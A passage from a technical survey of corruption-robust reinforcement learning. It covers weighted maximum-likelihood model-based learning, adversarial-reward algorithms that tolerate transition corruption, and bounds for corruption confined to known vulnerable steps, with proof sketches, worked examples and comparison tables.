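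1. Find the model in the confidence set whose best policy has the highest value at the starting state, and follow that policy for the whole episode.
2. Compute a weight for each step of the trajectory.
3. Find the model m̂ in the confidence set with the highest weighted log-likelihood.
4. Keep only the models whose weighted log-likelihood is within β² of m̂'s at every step h.

The tolerance is β = 5 ln B · √(ln(|𝓜|/δ)) + 7αC. Since α is proportional to 1/C, β doesn't grow with C. In the example with the swapped probabilities, β² is about 287 for δ = 0.05. Without weights, a learner using this tolerance would permanently discard the correct model after about 520 false observations.

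Like GOLF, CR-OMLE is optimistic only about the value at the start of the episode. It adds no bonus to the value function, so the proof doesn't have to count possible bonuses and the algorithm doesn't need a core set.

### From likelihood to total variation

The main step of the proof shows that a model with a high weighted likelihood must be close to the nominal model in total variation. Let r = p_m(s′ | s, a)/p(s′ | s, a) be the ratio of the candidate model's transition probability to the nominal model's. The proof uses half the logarithm of r, which is at most √r − 1.

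On clean data, the average of √r − 1 is −½ Σ (√p_m − √p)², where the sum runs over next states. The sum is the squared Hellinger distance, which is at least TV², so each clean observation lowers the wrong model's score relative to the nominal model's by at least TV²/2 on average.

Corruption changes each probability p by at most c_k p. The average of √r − 1 therefore changes by at most

c_k Σ p |√r − 1| ≤ c_k Σ p |r − 1| = c_k Σ |p_m − p| = 2c_k TV.

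Corruption has to be a relative change because, if the adversary could add a fixed amount to a tiny p, that amount would multiply a ratio r that might be very large.

The published proof instead splits next states by whether the adversary raised or lowered their probability. One of its inequalities fails when the adversary lowers a state's probability and the candidate also assigns that state a lower probability than the nominal model does. Using √r − 1 throughout, as above, fixes the step and changes only constants.

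Adding up the weighted observations gives

½ Σ w_i ln r_i ≤ −½ Σ w_i TV_i² + 2 Σ w_i c_i TV_i + random error.

Because |ln r| is at most ln B, the random error is of order ln²B · ln(|𝓜|/δ), plus a fraction of the first sum and a multiple of the second. The left side is at least zero for m̂, since m̂ fits the weighted data at least as well as the nominal model does. As in the proof for CR-Eluder-UCB, the weights keep the corruption sum to order αCβ, which is no larger than β². The weighted sum of squared distances between m̂ and the nominal model is therefore of order β². The same inequality keeps the nominal model in the confidence set.

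The simulation lemma turns this into a regret bound. The total reward in an episode is at most 1, so the optimistic model overestimates its policy's value by at most the sum of the total variation errors along the path. Moving between nominal and corrupted transitions adds at most HC over the whole run. The rest of the proof groups observations by weight, as in the analysis of CR-LSVI-UCB.

### Regret and the lower bound

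If the class contains the nominal model, the regret is with high probability at most of order

H ln B · √(K · dim · ln |𝓜|) + H · C · dim,

up to logarithms. Here dim is the eluder dimension with total variation in place of the difference between two functions. It is of order SA for tabular MDPs and d for linear ones. An infinite class needs a finite cover.

The factor ln |𝓜| reflects the difficulty of learning whole distributions. A tabular model has about S²A free probabilities per step, so, ignoring H, B and logarithms, the first term grows like S^{3/2}A√K, compared with √(SAK) for UCBVI. The bound is therefore most useful for classes much smaller than the set of all transition functions.

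For linear MDPs, the corruption term HdC matches the earlier lower bound of (H − 2)(d − 1)C/64, which holds when H ≥ 3 and K is at least of order dCH + H². The lower bound uses a problem in which the learner waits in one state and moves to a decision state with probability 1/H at each step. There, one of d actions earns the reward with probability 3/4 and the others with probability 1/4, and the best action can differ from step to step. The adversary can hide the best action by lowering its probability of success to 1/4, which uses 2 units of corruption each time. Because C limits the corruption at each step separately, the adversary can do this C/2 times at every step, which produces the factor H.

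All the probabilities at the decision state are 1/4 or 3/4, so relative and absolute changes are about equally large. The lower bound shows that the factor HdC is necessary, but not that regret must grow with the relative change when the adversary alters rare transitions.

### Comparison with weighted value regression

The two methods make different demands on the class of candidates, on computation and on the adversary.

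| | CR-LSVI-UCB | CR-OMLE |
|---|---|---|
| The class must contain | the nominal Bellman update of every value function | the nominal transition model |
| Other assumptions | a bonus class of limited size | known rewards and a finite B |
| Main computation | weighted regression and a maximisation for the uncertainty | weighted likelihood, a search for the most optimistic model and a maximisation for the uncertainty |
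| Corruption | rewards and transitions, by absolute change in the update | transitions only, by relative change |
| Needs to know C | yes, or a guess | yes, or a guess |

The first requirement is easier to meet for CR-OMLE when there are few plausible environments. If only one MDP is possible, a model class with one member would be enough for CR-OMLE, while the completeness condition of Ye and colleagues for CR-LSVI-UCB would still require the value class to contain r + p·V for every V. But the model has to predict the whole next state correctly, including details that never affect the reward.

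CR-OMLE is harder to compute because the learner searches through the models in every episode. For a finite class, the running time is proportional to |𝓜|KH. With ten states and two actions, a model has 180 free probabilities per step. If each can take 100 values, there are up to 10^360 models for that step. This is far too many to search, although the class is still small enough to learn from data because the logarithm of this number is only 829.

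Ye and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest two approximations. One adds a bonus to the value function instead of searching for an optimistic model. The other trains several models from different random seeds and estimates uncertainty from how much their predictions vary. They leave practical algorithms to future work and report no experiments.

If C is unknown, the learner can set α using a guess of C, as with CR-LSVI-UCB. A guess of √(K ln |𝓜|/dim) keeps the regret at the same rate as without corruption, provided C is no larger than the guess. Ye and colleagues leave open whether the model selection method of Wei and colleagues would also work for model-based learning.

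The offline algorithm CR-PMLE takes a fixed data set of K trajectories and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value over the confidence set. Corruption adds an error of order HC/K, divided by a measure of how well the data cover the state-action pairs.

Two other papers address related problems. *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics* (2024) treats errors in a learned representation of the state as corruption of a smaller, hidden MDP, and proves that GOLF is robust to these errors. Ye and colleagues had suggested extending their weights to representation learning. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) builds likelihood-based confidence sets from preference labels, a fraction ε of which may be corrupt. Its bound on the average log-likelihood ratio includes a term of order H√(dε), which doesn't shrink as the data set grows.

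## Adversarial rewards with a limited amount of transition corruption

COBE's regret bound grows with C_rew, so it is vacuous when the rewards change substantially in every episode. When the transitions are fixed, mirror descent avoids this dependence and keeps static regret at order √K for any sequence of rewards. In 2023, Jin and colleagues extended that result to transitions that an adversary can corrupt, with an algorithm whose static regret is of order √K + C_tr however the rewards change.

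The adversary in this setting chooses all the reward and transition functions before the first episode, and the learner sees only its own trajectory. The adversary knows the learner's algorithm but can't react to what happens during the run, so it is weaker than the pre-action adversary that COBE handles.

The setting doesn't need a nominal MDP. C_tr measures the total distance of the actual transitions from the central transitions, meaning the transition function that makes this total smallest. If going left from *start* reaches *good* with probability 0.4 instead of the nominal 0.9 in every episode, C_tr is zero, because 0.4 is the central value. Nominal regret would still be calculated with 0.9, which the learner never encounters.

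### Correcting the visit estimates

The algorithm starts from the 2019 method for fixed transitions, which keeps a confidence set of transition functions and divides each observed loss by u, the largest visit probability that any function in the set allows. To keep the central transitions in the set, Jin and colleagues widen the interval for each transition probability to order

√(p̂L/N) + (C_tr + L)/N,

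where N is the number of visits to the state-action pair and L is a logarithm. The second term has the same purpose as the corruption term in a widened bonus. With their constants and C_tr = 100, the intervals in the three-state example exclude nothing until a pair has more than 8,000 visits in a run of a million episodes.

The wider set may still exclude the transitions of a corrupted episode, so the loss estimates can be badly wrong in that episode. An estimate that is too low only attracts the learner to a state, but one that is too high drives the learner away from states that the best policy may need.

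Let c_k be the corruption in episode k, q⋆(s) the probability that the best fixed policy visits state s under the central transitions, and u_k(s) the learner's upper estimate of its own visit probability. Corruption changes a visit probability by at most c_k, so it can raise the best policy's total estimated loss by at most

Σ_k Σ_s q⋆(s) c_k/u_k(s).

This sum can be very large if the best policy often visits a state that the learner rarely visits. Subtracting a bonus of c_k/u_k(s) from the estimated loss would cancel it. The bonuses would add to the learner's regret only in proportion to its own planned visits, which are at most u_k(s), so they would add at most C_tr per state.

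The learner doesn't know c_k, but q⋆(s) is the same in every episode, so only the total of the bonuses matters. Jin and colleagues therefore group episodes by the size of u_k(s), so that values within a group differ by at most a factor of two. In each group, the learner subtracts a bonus of 4H/u_k(s) only in the first C_tr/(2H) episodes. An episode's corruption can't exceed 2H, so these bonuses add up to at least as much as the adversary can add to the estimates in that group.

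For example, suppose H = 2, C_tr = 100 and u stays at 0.01. Raising the visit probability to 0.5 in one episode uses 0.98 of the adversary's budget of 100 and raises the loss estimate by at most 49 on average. Using the whole budget this way can add about 5,000 to the estimated losses. The bonus is 800 in each of the first 25 episodes, or 20,000 in total, which more than offsets this increase. The learner plans to visit the state with probability at most 0.01, so the bonuses add at most 200 to its regret.

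Corruption can also make the mirror descent bound very large. The bound contains the sum of q̂ℓ̂² over state-action pairs, where q̂ is the planned visit probability and ℓ̂ is the estimated loss, and this sum can blow up when the real visit probability far exceeds u. Jin and colleagues replace relative entropy with a distance based on the log-barrier, which is the sum of −log q over all transitions. The bound then contains the sum of q̂²ℓ̂² instead. Since q̂ is at most u, each visited pair contributes at most 1, so an episode contributes at most H regardless of its transitions.

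### The size of the corruption term

The full static regret bound is of order

HX√(AK) + HX⁴A(1 + C_tr),

up to logarithms, where X is again the number of states counted over all steps. In the three-state example with K = 1,000,000, the first term is about 8,500 and each unit of C_tr adds 324. The corresponding coefficient in COBE's bound is SA = 6, without powers of H. Most of the factor X⁴A comes from bounding how far u exceeds the real visit probabilities. The lower bound from the combination lock is only of order C_tr/H, so there may be a lot of room for improvement.

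The leading term isn't optimal either, since newer methods achieve H√(XAK) when the transitions are fixed. One of them, from *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li and Tsuchiya, 2026), estimates each transition probability only once, after observing that transition a set number of times. An adversary that falsified those observations could cause a permanent error, so the method would need changes to tolerate corruption.

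### When C_tr is unknown

COBE's test can't find the right guess for C_tr when rewards are arbitrary. The test relies on a copy beating the best policy only through luck or corruption. But if going left gives more reward in the first half of the run and going right gives more in the second half, a copy that switches at the right time beats every fixed policy, so a failed test would give no information about the corruption.

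Jin and colleagues instead use a version of Corral, a controlling algorithm that treats each copy as an action in a bandit problem. Copy i assumes that C_tr is at most 2^i. After every episode, Corral adjusts the probability of choosing each copy based on the losses so far. This can leave a good copy with too little data, because a copy chosen with probability w learns from only a fraction w of the episodes. To compensate, whenever a copy's probability reaches a new low, Corral lowers that copy's estimated loss by as much as the copy's regret bound has just increased.

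This works only if the copy's regret grows in a predictable way as w falls, without multiplying C_tr by 1/w. STABILISE, a procedure that gives any suitable base learner this property, runs about log₂ K instances inside each copy, one for each range of w. Suppose a copy has w = 0.01. STABILISE assigns the episode to the instance for values between 1/128 and 1/64. If Corral chooses the copy, STABILISE passes the observations to the instance with probability 0.78 and otherwise discards them. The instance therefore learns from each episode assigned to it with probability 1/128, even when w changes within the range.

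As in COBE, the instance needs to tolerate only its share of the corruption, which averages at most 32. Jin and colleagues set its tolerance to 128 plus a logarithmic allowance for chance. Scaling the regret back up multiplies 128 by 128, giving 16,384, or four times the guess of 4,096. The corruption term therefore stays of order C_tr however small w becomes. The complete method has regret of order √K + C_tr without requiring C_tr as an input, but it adds extra logarithms to the bound and discards some data.

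### Rewards that mostly follow one distribution

If the learner knows C_tr, it can also benefit when most rewards come from one distribution. A second algorithm by Jin and colleagues has regret of order

min{√K, U + √(U C_rew)} + C_tr,

where U again depends on the gaps between actions. Apart from the C_tr term, this has the same form as the bound of Li and colleagues for fixed transitions.

This algorithm builds optimism into the transitions by lowering every estimated transition probability by the width of its confidence interval and sending the leftover probability directly to the end of the episode. Suppose the estimates for going left from *start* are 0.9 for *good* and 0.1 for *poor*, each with a width of 0.05. The learner plans with 0.85 and 0.05, and with a 0.1 chance that the episode ends at once. Ending early can only reduce the total loss, so with high probability no policy looks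 worse than it would under the central transitions. Within each phase, the learner optimises over the visit frequencies of one transition function instead of a whole confidence set, as the gap-dependent analysis requires.

Without the logarithms, U in the three-state example is

H³X²A/gap_min + Σ H²XA/gap(s, a) = 720 + 255 = 975,

with the sum over suboptimal pairs. Once the logarithms are back in, U is smaller than the algorithm's √K term only after about four million episodes, ignoring constants.

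### A little corruption in every episode

A bound that depends on total corruption can be uninformative even when the corruption is harmless. Suppose the probability of reaching *good* by going left from *start* alternates between 0.91 and 0.89. The best policy never changes, and its value differs from its average by only 0.008. But each episode adds 0.02 to C_tr, so after a million episodes C_tr is 20,000. With the coefficient of 324, the corruption term is about 6.5 million, although the total reward is at most 2 million. Even with a coefficient of 1, the bound would allow an average loss of 0.02 per episode, however long the run.

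C_tr alone is not enough to solve this problem. If the adversary installs a combination lock in a fixed share of episodes, C_tr also grows in proportion to K, and the actual regret is linear in K until K is exponential in H. A bound that is polynomial in H and depends only on C_tr must hold in both cases, so the learner needs other information about the corruption.

### Vulnerable steps

Schlisselberg and colleagues assume that the adversary can corrupt transitions only at Λ fixed steps of the episode, and that the learner knows which steps these are. At those steps, the adversary may choose any transitions in every episode. The transitions at all other steps are unknown but fixed, and the rewards are arbitrary throughout. A single misbehaving router counts as one vulnerable step only if packets always reach it at the same step. Otherwise, every step at which packets might reach it counts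 as vulnerable.

The method separates the transitions the adversary controls from those that stay fixed. Suppose the learner goes left, reaches a gate with fixed probability 0.9, and then pushes it. The adversary sets the probability that the gate opens to 1 in one episode and 0.1 in the next. The learner's probability of reaching the room behind the gate falls from 0.9 to 0.09, so its ordinary visit frequencies change between episodes, but its probability of reaching the gate is still 0.9.

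In general, a condition c lists the state, action and next state at every vulnerable step so far. The conditioned occupancy measure μ(s, a, c) multiplies the learner's action probabilities by the fixed transition probabilities along each path that agrees with c, and adds up the results. It leaves out the transitions at vulnerable steps, whose probabilities in episode k multiply to ρ_k(c). The ordinary visit probability is then

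q_k(s, a) = Σ_c μ(s, a, c) ρ_k(c),

and the policy's expected loss in the episode is

Σ μ(s, a, c) ρ_k(c) ℓ_k(s, a),

summed over states, actions and conditions. This is linear in μ, and the possible μ's form the same convex set in every episode. Mirror descent therefore works again, with ρ_kℓ_k as the changing loss.

The learner never has to estimate ρ_k. In the second episode, it reaches the room with probability 0.09 and divides the observed loss by μ = 0.9, so its estimate is on average a tenth of the true loss. For ordinary importance weighting this was an error. Here it is exactly ρ_kℓ_k, because a closed gate reduces every policy's chance of reaching the room by the same factor. (The algorithm has to replace μ with an upper estimate while it is still learning the fixed transitions.)

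The learner can base its actions on c, which records what happened at the vulnerable steps. Schlisselberg and colleagues prove that a policy with this memory can match any policy that depends on the whole history.

### How regret grows with the number of vulnerable steps

Against the best history-dependent policy, the main term in the regret bound is HS^Λ√(SA^{Λ+1}K), up to logarithmic factors. The factor S^Λ appears because each vulnerable transition has S possible outcomes, and μ treats each of them as certain. If the vulnerable steps are consecutive, the conditions must be consistent with each other, and the term falls to H√(S^{Λ+2}A^{Λ+1}K). (The paper's abstract has S^{Λ+1}, but the theorem and its choice of step size give S^{Λ+2}.) When every transition is adversarial, this term is close to the lower bound of Wang and colleagues.

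A second algorithm competes only with Markov policies and requires the vulnerable steps to be consecutive. When it reaches the first of these steps, it chooses a plan that specifies an action for every state at every vulnerable step. One episode then provides information about every plan that would have taken the same actions along the observed path, so the bound against Markov policies, H√(S³A^{Λ+1}K), does not depend exponentially on S. However, there are A^{SΛ} plans, or about a billion for ten states, two actions and three vulnerable steps, and no efficient version is known. The first algorithm runs in time polynomial in S^Λ and A^Λ.

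The table shows the main terms, in millions and without logarithms, for H = 20, S = 10, A = 2 and K = 100 million. The total reward is at most 2,000 million, and the other terms add about 58 million to every entry.

| Vulnerable steps | History-dependent benchmark, any positions | History-dependent benchmark, consecutive | Markov benchmark, consecutive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 179 | 57 | 18 |
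| 3 | 2,530 | 253 | 25 |

The factor A^{Λ+1} is unavoidable because an adversary can use Tian and colleagues' lock on the vulnerable steps. The secret sequence then has Λ + 1 actions, one at each vulnerable step and one after the last.

If the learner knows only the number of vulnerable steps, it can run one copy of the algorithm for every possible set of positions and use a bandit algorithm to choose among the copies. If three of 20 steps are vulnerable, there are 1,140 such sets. Only the chosen copy gets useful data, so the bandit algorithm has to pick a copy at random in a fraction K^{−1/3} of the episodes. This adds regret of order K^{2/3}, which Schlisselberg and colleagues believe is more than necessary.

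### Matching the guarantee to the corruption

The next table compares how the three kinds of bound grow with K in the worst case. The first column of results is for COBE and nominal regret, and the other two are for static regret.

| What the adversary changes | COBE, √K + C_rew + C_tr | Jin and colleagues, √K + C_tr | Schlisselberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rewards in every episode, no transitions | K | √K | √K |
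| Everything in a few episodes | √K | √K | √K times a factor exponential in H |
| Transitions at one known step in every episode | K | K | √K |
| Transitions at all steps in every episode | K | K | √K times a factor exponential in H |

The first row applies, for example, to a delivery company whose road tolls change arbitrarily every day while the roads stay the same. C_rew is proportional to K, so COBE's bound is vacuous, while static regret stays at order √K. Static regret is a sensible measure here because the company actually pays the tolls. It would be a poor measure for click fraud, where enough false clicks can make a bad advertisement the best fixed choice under the corrupted rewards.

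COBE can give the more useful guarantee when only transitions are corrupt. In the three-state example with K = 1,000,000 and C_tr = 10,000, its bound is about 62,000 out of a total reward of 1,000,000, leaving out logarithms and powers of H. Jin and colleagues' bound exceeds 3.2 million on a scale where the total reward is 2 million. Only the factors of X, A and H cause this difference. Static and nominal regret differ by at most order C_rew + C_tr, so a static regret bound of √K + C_tr implies COBE's nominal regret bound in terms of K and the corruption budgets.

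Whether corruption is limited by a total budget or confined to known steps changes how fast the regret bound grows. With one vulnerable step out of 20, the bound of Schlisselberg and colleagues in the earlier table is about 71 million out of a possible 2,000 million, even if the adversary rewrites that step in all 100 million episodes. C_tr could then be as large as 200 million, and a bound of √K + C_tr with the coefficient HX⁴A would be vacuous.

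Suppose instead that the adversary completely rewrites 100 of a billion episodes, each with 50 steps and two actions. C_tr is at most 10,000, so √K + C_tr is about 42,000, compared with a total reward of 50 billion. Any step may be corrupt, so all steps count as vulnerable in the location-based bound, and its factor √(A^H K) alone is about a trillion. The figures for both bounds omit factors polynomial in S, A and H.
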